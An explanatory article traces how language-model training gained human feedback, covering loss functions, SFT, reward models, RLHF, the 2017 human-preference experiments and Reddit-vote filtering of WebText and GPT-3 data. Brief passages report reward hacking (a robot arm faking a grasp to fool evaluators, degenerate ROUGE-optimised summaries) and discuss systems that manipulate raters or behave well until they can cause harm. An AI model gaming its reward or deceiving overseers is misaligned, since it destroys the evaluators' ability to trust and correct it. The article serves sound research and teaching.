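# Why language models got a human feedback stage: from Reddit-filtered pretraining to instruction tuning and RLHF

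## How language models are trained, and three ways to add human judgment

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and can generate new text by repeatedly picking a likely continuation. Developers train it in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, mostly web pages. All later training is called post-training. Its best-known component is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's outputs and further training makes the kind they preferred more likely.

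Developers can add human judgment to this process in three ways. They can choose which text the model trains on, have people write good answers for it to imitate, and ask people which of two answers is better, then train the model on those choices. Choosing text is as old as pretraining, since someone always has to decide what to include. Between 2019 and 2022, developers added written answers and comparisons, both of which usually require paying people.

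### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. In the textbook chapter *Large Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy four-word vocabulary. Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer string.

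Training needs a measure of how far off the model was, which practitioners call the loss. In pretraining, the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log p(actual next token)

If the text goes on with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it goes on with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. If the model had given the right token a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. The training procedure averages the loss over a batch of text, adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numerical settings, often billions of them) slightly to lower that average, and repeats this with the next batch. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is always the token that comes next, so models can be trained on enormous amounts of it. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human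 feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

A model needs a good deal of knowledge to reach a low loss. One that puts a high probability on "Virginia Woolf" after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" has learned a fact. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model can learn to associate professors only with male pronouns in the same way, if its training text repeatedly includes sentences that begin "The professor said that he". The loss treats both cases alike because it has no term for truth or for usefulness to the reader.

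### What a base model does with a request

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. It treats a request as text to continue. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Post-training*, describe two failures from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. The prompt "Explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences" produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." The prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" produced "The small dog crossed the road."

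These continuations are quite reasonable as predictions, though useless as answers. A line asking for an explanation of the moon landing could easily appear in a list of similar lines, such as a page of classroom exercises, and nothing in the prompt rules that out. Size alone does not fix the problem. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush, moved on to the governor of Florida and John McCain, and then produced dated news items and web page metadata. Tülu 3 405B, a model with post-training, gave only Bush's name and his dates in office.

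So the base model had the fact. A user can often get at such facts by arranging the prompt so that an answer is the likeliest thing to come next, for instance by writing "Q:", the question, and then "A:". That is a workable trick for an expert and an awkward one for everybody else. (The contrast is also softer than it used to be. Lambert notes that base models are becoming more flexible, partly because developers now mix better data into pretraining and its late phases.)

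The underlying problem is a mismatch of objectives. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) states that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". Each of the three places for human judgment addresses that mismatch differently.

### Choosing the pretraining text

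Developers collect 10 to 20 times more text than they use, by Lambert's estimate. Automatic filters discard much of the rest. Quality filters are small models that score each document, and developers often build them to favor text resembling Wikipedia, books or particular websites. Other filters remove duplicates, boilerplate and toxic language.

Jurafsky and Martin call both quality and safety filtering subjective, and the side effects support their view. Toxicity classifiers flag harmless text by speakers of minority dialects such as African American English. Models trained on the filtered text are somewhat less toxic but also worse at detecting toxicity.

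Filtering the training data changes what the model imitates but not the loss function. A model trained only on excellent pages learns to predict excellent pages, so whether it answers a question depends on how often answers follow questions in those pages. Filtering also works on whole documents, so developers can't use it to mark one response to a request as better than another.

### Writing demonstrations

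In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue training a base model on prompts paired with demonstrations, which are answers that people write for the model to imitate. The loss is still the negative log-probability of each actual token, as in pretraining, now summed over the tokens of the written answer. Only the data differ, in that an answer always follows a question, whereas on a web page another question might follow it.

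Instruction tuning is a form of SFT that covers many tasks at once, each phrased as an instruction, such as to translate a sentence, summarize an article or say whether a review is favorable. Many writers, including Jurafsky and Martin, use the two terms interchangeably. The aim is a model that follows instructions in general, including for tasks it wasn't trained on. To test this, Jurafsky and Martin explain, evaluators group similar tasks into clusters and hold back a whole cluster from training. Holding back a single dataset would show little, because the model could still train on others for the same task. Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of about 1,600 tasks, includes 25 datasets for deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

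SFT takes little compute because its datasets often contain only thousands of examples. Writing those examples is the expensive part, although developers can cut the cost by using templates to convert older datasets into instructions or by having a language model draft the examples.

Yang describes subtler limits of SFT in the Stanford lecture *Post-training*. Some requests, such as one for a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper, have no single right answer, but SFT trains the model toward one particular story. The loss also treats all wrong tokens equally. If the demonstration reads "Avatar is a fantasy TV show", a model that moves a tenth of its probability from "fantasy" to "adventure" gets the same loss as one that moves it to "musical", though a reader would forgive only the first error. Demonstrations also contain only good answers, so they don't show the model what to avoid.

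### Comparing outputs

A comparison is a person's judgment that one of two or more outputs is better. Comparisons are easier to give than demonstrations, since someone who could not write a decent poem can still choose between two. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, and this is a core reason the method works.

Asking people which of two summaries is better tends to get more reliable answers than asking them to score one out of ten, mainly because people use scales differently. Yang shows a summary of a news story about an earthquake and asks whether it deserves 4.1, 6.6 or 3.2, which nobody can say with any confidence. However, a comparison only shows which output is better, and both may be wrong.

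Comparisons become useful for training by way of a reward model. This is usually a language model whose final layer, the part that outputs token probabilities, developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. (Anthropic's papers, such as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call it a preference model.) It takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, links scores to choices. If responses A and B have scores rA and rB, then

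P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.2, the difference is 1, and the reward model predicts that a labeler would pick A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 5.2 and 4.2 also give 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. A score therefore has no meaning by itself, and it doesn't measure whether a response is true.

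The reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeler's choice. In the example, if the labeler picked A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the labeler picked B, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and training then lowers A's score relative to B's. After many thousands of comparisons, the model can score responses that no person has looked at.

### Training against the reward model

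Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts. In RLHF, the language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score applies to the whole response, whereas SFT trains the model to reproduce a fixed text token by token.

Left to itself this process goes wrong, so the objective has two parts:

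maximize: average r(x, y) − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's response and r is the reward model's score. The first term pushes the model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. The second, the KL penalty, keeps the model close to the one it started from, usually the product of SFT. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and the constant β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single response, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model. If β is 0.1 and a response has become ten times as probable, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 points of reward.

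The penalty is needed because the reward model is an estimate built from a limited set of comparisons, and its scores become unreliable on text unlike anything the labelers saw. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* warns that without the penalty, optimization can produce gibberish that earns a high reward. Jurafsky and Martin add that optimizing for reward on a comparatively small amount of preference data can make the model lose most of what it learned in pretraining. A large β guards against both problems, but the model then barely improves.

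### Found preferences, collected preferences and reinforcement learning

Developers get collected preferences by asking people, such as paid labelers, to choose between outputs. They infer found preferences from behavior that was happening anyway. For example, on Reddit, a discussion site where users vote posts and replies up or down, a post can serve as the prompt, the replies as the outputs, and the votes as the ranking.

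Found preferences are plentiful and cost almost nothing, but the voters weren't asked to judge what the developer wants to know. A reply may get votes because it is funny or was posted early. The replies are also written by people, whereas Lambert reports that comparisons seem to help most when they involve outputs from the model being trained or a closely related one, though the evidence for this is not well documented.

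Developers can use Reddit votes at different stages of training. They can use votes to choose web pages for pretraining, and the model then learns to predict all the text on those pages. They can also use votes to rank two replies to the same post, then train a reward model on the comparison. Only the second use provides training data about which of two responses is worse.

Whether preferences are found or collected is a separate question from whether training uses reinforcement learning. The name RLHF combines a kind of data, human comparisons, with a training procedure, reinforcement learning, and people often argue about the two as if they were one thing. Developers can use comparisons without reinforcement learning, for example by generating several responses and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method, trains the language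 model on the preferred and rejected responses themselves, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning can also work without comparisons when a program can check the result, such as a sum or a piece of code that has to pass tests. Evidence that comparisons improve a model therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning does.

Reinforcement learning can also be used without first fine-tuning a model on demonstrations. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that combined the stages, went through SFT and then reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had no such supervised stage that year and fine-tuned their models through reinforcement learning, apart from a preliminary step that they likened to simple prompting.

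## Where training on human judgments came from, 2015 to 2018

Before there were large language models, two groups of researchers arrived at nearly the same method of training models on human judgments, for largely different reasons. Translation and summarization researchers wanted to fix particular faults in the text their models produced. AI safety researchers were thinking about future systems whose goals would be too complicated to write in code, and they hoped to teach those goals through feedback.

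### Exposure bias

During pretraining, a model predicts the next token of text that a person wrote, but when it generates text, it continues its own words. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues called this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). If a model picks a bad word 2% of the time, the chance of at least one bad word in a 30-word sentence is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. After that word, the model is continuing a sentence unlike those it trained on, so further errors become more likely.

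An obvious fix is to feed the model some of its own predictions during training. Ranzato and colleagues at Facebook pointed out that this is flawed because the right answer at each position is still the word at that position in the human text. If the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", training pushes it to write "walk" again.

They also objected that researchers trained these models one word at a time but judged them on whole outputs, usually with an automatic metric. BLEU, the usual metric for translation, measures how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in a human translation. ROUGE, the usual one for summaries, measures a similar overlap with a human summary. Ordinary training can't maximize these scores directly because it relies on calculating how a tiny change in the model's parameters affects the score, and a count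 of matching words moves in jumps. Reinforcement learning requires only a score for each finished output. It also addresses exposure bias, since the model trains on its own output.

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word strings, so a model starting from scratch and picking words at random would almost never produce one worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues therefore trained their model on human text first and moved to reinforcement learning gradually. It beat models trained only on word prediction at summarization, translation and image captioning, at least when every model chose the most likely word at each step. InstructGPT's training later followed the same order, but in 2015 the reward was overlap with a reference text, and no person judged the outputs during training.

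### High ROUGE scores and poor readability

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) used reinforcement learning to train a model to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling each word according to its probability and another by always choosing the most likely word. Training made the sampled summary more likely if it had the higher ROUGE score of the two, and less likely if it had the lower score.

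For each of 100 articles, five human raters then scored the summaries from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written which.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Word prediction, then reinforcement learning on ROUGE | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Word prediction, then both objectives together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE score wrote the summaries that people found hardest to read. These summaries tended to end in a run of sentence fragments. One summary of a story about the racing driver Jenson Button included "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary scored 50 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the ordinary model's summary of the same story. Fragments can score well because ROUGE counts words that match the reference summary and doesn't penalize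 bad grammar.

To remedy this, Paulus and colleagues kept the word-prediction loss in the objective alongside the ROUGE reward, which pulled the model back toward normal sentences. The KL penalty does a similar job in RLHF. Readability improved only slightly over the ordinary model, from 6.76 to 7.04, and they gave no margin of error. The more readable summaries could still be false. For example, the combined model's summary of the Button story nonsensically put him in "the 11 races in Bahrain".

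The paper's abstract reports both the score of 41.16 and more readable summaries, but these came from different models. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) excludes the model trained purely on ROUGE from its comparison because of its poor readability. ROUGE had been a tolerable way to compare models, but it became much less informative once a model was trained on it. If the aim was text that people liked, it made sense to try basing the reward on their judgments.

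### Human ratings of translations

The first attempt to improve a working translation system with human ratings went badly. Julia Kreutzer and colleagues used 148,000 ratings on a five-star scale, which an e-commerce company's users had given to translations of about 70,000 product titles. Similar methods had worked with simulated ratings, so the researchers suspected that the real ones were too unreliable. They proposed learning from users' behavior in a search task instead, an early case of found preferences. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) later cited this episode as evidence that noise in real-world feedback can prevent learning completely.

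In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tried again with more careful raters. They recruited university students who knew German and English well and showed them 800 translated sentences from TED talks. Sixteen students rated the translations on a five-point scale, and 14 others compared them in pairs.

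Agreement between raters was poor for both ratings and comparisons. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, ratings scored 0.23 and comparisons 0.24. Correcting for harsh and lenient raters raised agreement on ratings to 0.28, but there is no equivalent correction for comparisons. Students were more consistent with their own earlier answers when comparing (0.51) than when rating (0.40), but there were so few students that the difference could easily be chance. These results count somewhat against the common view that comparisons are more reliable than ratings, but they come from one small study of one task, and the students reported trouble choosing between translations that were similar or similarly bad.

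The next step was to train a reward model on each kind of feedback and then train the translation system against it. This raised the system's score from 27.0 BLEU to 28.1 with the reward model trained on ratings and to 27.8 with the one trained on comparisons. Training on the 800 rated translations without a reward model gave only 27.5. The reward model helped because it could score any number of new translations during training. Fine-tuning on human translations of TED talks would have gained about 7 points, so the ratings were a weak substitute where such translations existed.

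To keep the reward model from overfitting to only 800 human-rated translations, Kreutzer and colleagues drew about four in five of its training batches from 90,000 other translations that a program had scored with BLEU. They also measured the final improvement with BLEU and two other automatic metrics, and didn't ask people whether the new translations were better.

### Why a safety researcher wanted human feedback

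Paul Christiano came to the subject through AI safety and began writing about it in 2015. He later said he had thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the system toward highly rated actions. The alternative he had in mind was to specify human values as a mathematical function for the system to maximize.

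He called a system that chooses actions this way approval-directed. According to a later essay, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, such a system is appealing partly because it wouldn't lie to its supervisors, since they wouldn't want it to. The essay warns that this is much less simple than it sounds. One objection is that a thorough enough search for actions that people rate highly will also find actions that merely fool or manipulate them.

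Christiano himself expected problems with training on human judgments. People find it hard to judge the consequences of complicated actions, and a capable system might behave well until it could do serious harm, too quickly for anyone to stop it. He was interested in ways to help people judge better. In one, called amplification, a person works with AI assistants on questions too hard for the person alone. Developers train a better system on the results, and copies of it become the assistants for the next round. In another, called debate, two AI systems argue and a person decides who won. 80,000 Hours (2018) gave the reasoning for debate in notes to a podcast interview with Christiano: if one system may attack the other's ideas in any way it likes and the defense always seems to succeed, then probably no attack would have worked. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that nobody knows whether honesty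 is the winning strategy in such debates.

Both schemes involve training on judgments that are expensive to get, so someone first had to show that such training worked in a simple case. Christiano also thought researchers would learn more about the deeper problems by building the basic version and watching it fail than by predicting the failures from theory.

In *Efficient feedback*, an undated essay on Arbital, he applied the idea to a system that answers questions. Demonstrations tie the system to one answer when many would be good. They also teach it to answer as a person would, even when it should do something else, such as admit that it doesn't know a fact any person would know. Over a whole conversation, users would react to the system's peculiar mistakes and ask things that no one asks another person, so the system would drift away from its training data. This resembles exposure bias,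 except that some of the unfamiliar text comes from users.

If people score the system's own answers instead, these problems shrink, but each new version of the system gives new answers that need new scores. Christiano suggested training an evaluator, now called a reward model, to predict the scores and using it to train the answering system, with both learning in parallel. He was unsure whether the evaluator should give absolute scores or compare answers. Comparisons would still work as the answers improved, whereas people would have to keep adjusting a fixed scale.

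Christiano recalled that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many who worked on alignment, thought training on human evaluations was too expensive to be practical. Their doubts were reasonable, because a reinforcement learning system might need thousands of hours of practice, and nobody could pay a person to watch all of it. Christiano's own grant proposal also raised the issue of cost. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016), a Future of Life Institute page, lists a recommended $50,000 for his project on human oversight, and the summary there says that human control becomes more limiting and expensive as AI becomes more capable.

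### The 2017 experiment

Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. That July, his manager, Dario Amodei, told Wiblin (2017) in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* that the lab's safety team consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person about to start. Amodei also described the lab's wider agenda as reinforcement learning across many environments, which probably explains why the first experiments used video games and simulated robots.

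Christiano considered starting with synthetic feedback, in which a program gives the judgments in place of a person, following a known rule. That would have been enough to show that a system could learn from a practical number of judgments, but Amodei persuaded him that using real people from the start would be more compelling.

The result was a joint project between OpenAI and DeepMind, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, described. Three processes ran at the same time:

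1. The agent, which is the program that plays the game or moves the robot, practiced and tried to maximize the reward that the reward model predicted.
2. A person watched pairs of clips of its behavior, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The person could also call a tie or decline to judge.
3. The reward model trained on all the choices so far, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

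The reward for a clip was the sum of the predicted rewards at each moment in it. Christiano and colleagues modified the formula by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, since a tired person can press the wrong button even when the right answer is obvious. They also trained several reward models at once and mostly asked about pairs on which those models disagreed. (This was meant to save labor, but on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.)

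The main tests used tasks that already had a score, which the researchers hid from the agent so they could compare it with one trained on the real score. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning. On a task with a four-legged robot, human feedback clearly beat synthetic feedback, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright.

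Seven Atari games were harder, but with 5,500 human comparisons the agent improved at most of them. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than an agent trained on the real score. Players score in Enduro by passing cars, which an agent rarely does by chance, but people gave the agent credit for getting closer. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The results with human feedback come from single runs, while those with synthetic feedback are averages of several, so small differences mean little.

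The researchers also taught behaviors for which no score existed. Using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, they trained a one-legged simulated robot to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this with a reward function that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip. The task suited Christiano's approach because most people can recognize a backflip, but very few could specify one in terms of joint speeds and angles. Other agents learned to run on one leg, from 800 comparisons, and to keep level with other cars in Enduro, from about 1,300. The researchers gave the feedback for these behaviors themselves, whereas contractors had supplied most of the feedback for the scored tasks.

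### How the agents exploited the feedback

In one version of the experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score any, which led to endless rallies. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explained in *Learning through human feedback* that the agent kept exploring after the feedback stopped and reached situations no one had judged. The reward model's estimates were unreliable there, and where they were too high, the agent learned the wrong behavior. Collecting new comparisons throughout training largely prevented this, because people could mark down the odd behavior as it appeared.

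OpenAI described another failure, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved of this behavior. More feedback of the same kind would not have fixed the problem, because the reward model had accurately learned what they approved of. The researchers solved it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

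The summaries that Paulus and colleagues' raters disliked had earned high scores from a crude formula. The simulated robot arm's scores came from people, but it still learned behavior that earned their approval without doing what they wanted. Adding white lines was an easy fix for the arm. An equivalent fix is less clear for a long answer on a subject the evaluator doesn't know, and Christiano wanted amplification and debate for such cases.

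### What the result did to the cost objection

According to Leike and colleagues, the agents needed human judgments on only about 0.1% of their behavior. Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of this feedback for the Atari games. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours, or about $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of computing for the same training run cost about $25. They argued that because the two costs were so close, there was already little to gain from reducing the amount of feedback further.

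Leike and colleagues were more cautious, although all three had worked on the same experiment. They wrote that reviewing hundreds or thousands of pairs was still too much for real-world problems. The disagreement depends on how long a judgment takes. People needed three to five seconds to compare two clips. If comparing two passages of text took a minute, 5,000 comparisons would take 83 hours and cost about $600 at the same wage, or more if the judges needed expertise. A research lab could still afford that. The experiment therefore showed that training on human evaluations could be practical, but it left open how many judgments a language task would need and whether people could make them well.

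Others soon built on the method. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, by Ibarz and colleagues in 2018, added demonstrations. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), the agent first trained on human play, and the reward model then treated clips of human play as better than anything the agent did. In November 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposed learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training an agent to maximize it, as a general research program for getting agents to do what their users intend.

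### The first try with language models

Christiano thought language was the most important place to test these ideas, since amplification and debate both depend on systems that can discuss what they are doing. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, helped him build a prototype with LSTM language models. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. LSTMs were a standard design before the transformer, the architecture behind later large language models. Christiano recalled only that the prototype "didn't look promising enough to scale up". He gave no measurements, so it's unclear whether the models were too weak, the feedback too sparse or the training faulty.

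He had planned to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. He later judged that both estimates were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, was more convinced that language models were the right thing to work on, and wanted to start with human feedback and then move on to debate. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models. The team spent much of its effort building training infrastructure while colleagues at OpenAI were developing GPT-2. It completed its first project, the work of Ziegler and colleagues, in 2019.

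## Pretraining on pages chosen by Reddit votes, and what went wrong, 2019 to 2021

While Irving's team was building tools for training on human feedback, Radford and other colleagues at OpenAI used human judgment with much less effort, by letting Reddit users' votes decide which web pages GPT-2 would train on. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and used the same kind of pages again for GPT-3 in 2020, both as training text and as examples of good text. Both models wrote fluently, but researchers soon measured serious faults in them.

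### WebText

The plan for GPT-2 depended on varied text. Radford, Wu and colleagues speculated in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that a large enough model would learn to perform tasks because web pages contain examples of people performing them. One page in the training data quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and finds the French "parfum" somewhat better. A model that predicts the next word there is practicing translation. Such passages are in effect demonstrations, although nobody wrote them for a model to imitate. Most earlier language models had trained on a single kind of text, such as news, Wikipedia or fiction, which would contain fewer kinds of task.

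The obvious source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages many times larger than any dataset then in use, but its quality was poor. Trinh and Le, who had used it, found that many documents were mostly unintelligible, and so did OpenAI. Trinh and Le got their best results by keeping only documents similar to the test they wanted their model to pass. Radford and colleagues didn't want to decide in advance which tasks their model would perform. Paying people to sort the whole archive would have been extremely expensive.

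They therefore collected every page linked from a Reddit post with at least 3 karma, the points a post earns from votes. This produced 45 million links. After they dropped links created after December 2017, removed duplicates and did some cleaning, slightly over 8 million documents remained, totaling 40 GB of text. They left out Wikipedia because many tests draw on it. They called the dataset WebText.

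OpenAI didn't publish WebText, so Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen built an open replica using the same method. The replica also came to 40 GB, with 8,013,769 documents, according to the documentation of OpenWebText2, a later and larger version. Much of what outsiders know about WebText comes from studying this replica, but *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the two datasets overlap by only about 29%.

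GPT-2 beat the best published results on seven of eight language modeling datasets without training on any of them. OpenAI trained all four sizes of GPT-2 on WebText and reported no comparison with a similar model trained on raw Common Crawl, so how much the Reddit votes contributed is unknown.

### How GPT-3 extended the votes to the rest of the web

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters to GPT-2's 1.5 billion, and it needed far more text than Reddit links could supply. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, explain that OpenAI went back to Common Crawl. They trained a classifier to tell curated text (WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books) from ordinary Common Crawl pages, and used it to score each page from 0 to 1.

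They then kept or discarded each page partly at random. The rule compares the page's score with a random number drawn from a Pareto distribution, and at OpenAI's setting it works out to

P(keep) = (2 − score)⁻⁹

The filter always kept pages that scored 1. Pages that scored 0.9 had a 42% chance of being kept, those that scored 0.5 had a 2.6% chance, and those that scored 0 had a 1 in 512 chance. Brown and colleagues wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also a few unlike the examples. Filtering and removing duplicates reduced 45 TB of compressed text to 570 GB. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) puts the share discarded at about 98.7%.

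OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on an expanded WebText directly, and repeated it more often than most of the other data:

| Dataset | Tokens (billions) | Share of training | Times seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered Common Crawl | 410 | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 3% | 3.4 |

WebText2 made up less than 4% of the available tokens but 22% of what GPT-3 trained on. Reddit votes also influenced datasets outside OpenAI. *AboutMe* (2024) notes that the builders of The Pile, an open training dataset, used OpenWebText2 to filter their own Common Crawl text.

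It is hard to say whether the filter improved GPT-3. Brown and colleagues reported a lower loss on several samples of outside text but gave no detailed analysis. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, cite a 2021 experiment in which aggressive filtering with this kind of classifier made models worse at downstream tasks. By contrast, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) credit aggressive filtering with significant benchmark gains for two newer datasets, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, though it removed 90% of the data. So classifiers can help, but the results probably depend a good deal on which texts developers choose as examples of quality.

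### Whose writing the filter favors

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's description, using equal parts of the WebText replica, Wikipedia and a books collection as examples of good text. Their version distinguished these sources from Common Crawl with 91.7% accuracy. They then ran it on 910,000 articles from student newspapers at 1,410 American high schools, which they could match to census data by ZIP code.

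Subject matter affected the score most. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and an article about sports scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points, and doubling its length raised it by 9.

The effects of a school's location were smaller. All else equal, a school in an entirely rural county scored about 7 points below one in an entirely urban county. Doubling local home values added 1 point, as did a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with a degree. All the school characteristics together explained only about 14% of the variation in scores. Still, these characteristics tend to occur together, so the gap between a wealthy city district and a poor rural one can be considerable.

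The filter also measured other kinds of quality poorly. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between articles from news sites that fact-checkers rate as reliable and articles from sites they rate as unreliable. The filter's scores for 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam correlated only weakly with the examiners' grades (0.12) and depended much more on the essay topic. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

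The audit has limits. High school newspapers are an unusual kind of writing, and the sample included only schools that used a particular website template. Only a third of the good examples came from Reddit links, so votes alone can't explain the results. Gururangan and colleagues also tested the filter, not a model trained on its output. But the replica is far from representative of the web. One percent of its sites supply 75% of its documents, and the BBC and *The Guardian* supply the most.

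### What a vote on a link measures

A Reddit post starts with one point, so it needs only two more upvotes than downvotes to reach 3 karma. Radford and colleagues took that score as a rough sign that other users found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny". The GPT-3 paper's acknowledgments thank the millions of people who created, indexed or upvoted the content, none of whom had been asked to judge training data.

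The votes don't show which of those three reasons applied. They also don't show whether the page was true or well written, since a user can vote on the headline without opening the link. OpenAI used the score only as a cutoff, so a page with 3 points counted the same as one with 30,000. OpenAI blocked some communities, but upvotes from the rest counted equally, whether they came from a community of racists or of chemists. Reddit's users also weren't typical readers. In 2016, 71% were men and 59% were between 18 and 29.

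For a developer who wants a helpful assistant, the biggest limitation of votes on links is that they don't judge responses to a request. An upvote on a news story shows that someone thought it was worth sharing, but not how well it answers a question. Votes on replies to a post come closer to measuring that, and researchers later used them as training labels.

### Continuing a request

The test scores below come from models that developers replaced long ago. The scores show what was wrong with language models between 2019 and 2021, when OpenAI and others were deciding what to do about it.

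The most basic fault was that a model might continue a request without fulfilling it. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments in French, including one for a story about a child who wants to know all about the games of the gods. Given the same prompt, InstructGPT began a story about a lost and exhausted frog looking for a time machine. They chose the prompt to show this contrast, but they didn't select among the outputs.

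The failure came from the training objective and the data together. As with the request about the moon landing, more text like the prompt was a reasonable prediction. Neither the model's size nor its command of French explains the failure, since GPT-3 was the largest model of its family and its French was fine.

An older test, LAMBADA, roughly measures the same problem by having a model supply the last word of a passage. Radford and colleagues found that most of GPT-2's wrong answers were words that could sensibly continue the sentence but couldn't end it. Ruling out common function words raised its accuracy from 53% to 63%. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues instead put several completed fill-in-the-blank examples in the prompt, which raised accuracy from 76% to 86%. Evidently GPT-3 could do better once the prompt made the task clear. The same format lowered the accuracy of the smallest model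 in the family by almost 20%, so a model had to be fairly large to benefit from the examples.

Customers seem to have learned to work around the problem. Ouyang and colleagues report that people seldom sent plain instructions to the ordinary GPT-3 models, so OpenAI needed labelers to write the first batch for training InstructGPT.

### Sensitivity to wording and order

The usual workaround was a few-shot prompt, which contains several solved examples followed by the one the user wants solved. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues showed how unreliable this was in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). They gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters four movie reviews labeled positive or negative, and asked it to label another. Changing only the order of the four examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, little better than chance, to 93.4%, close to the best published results.

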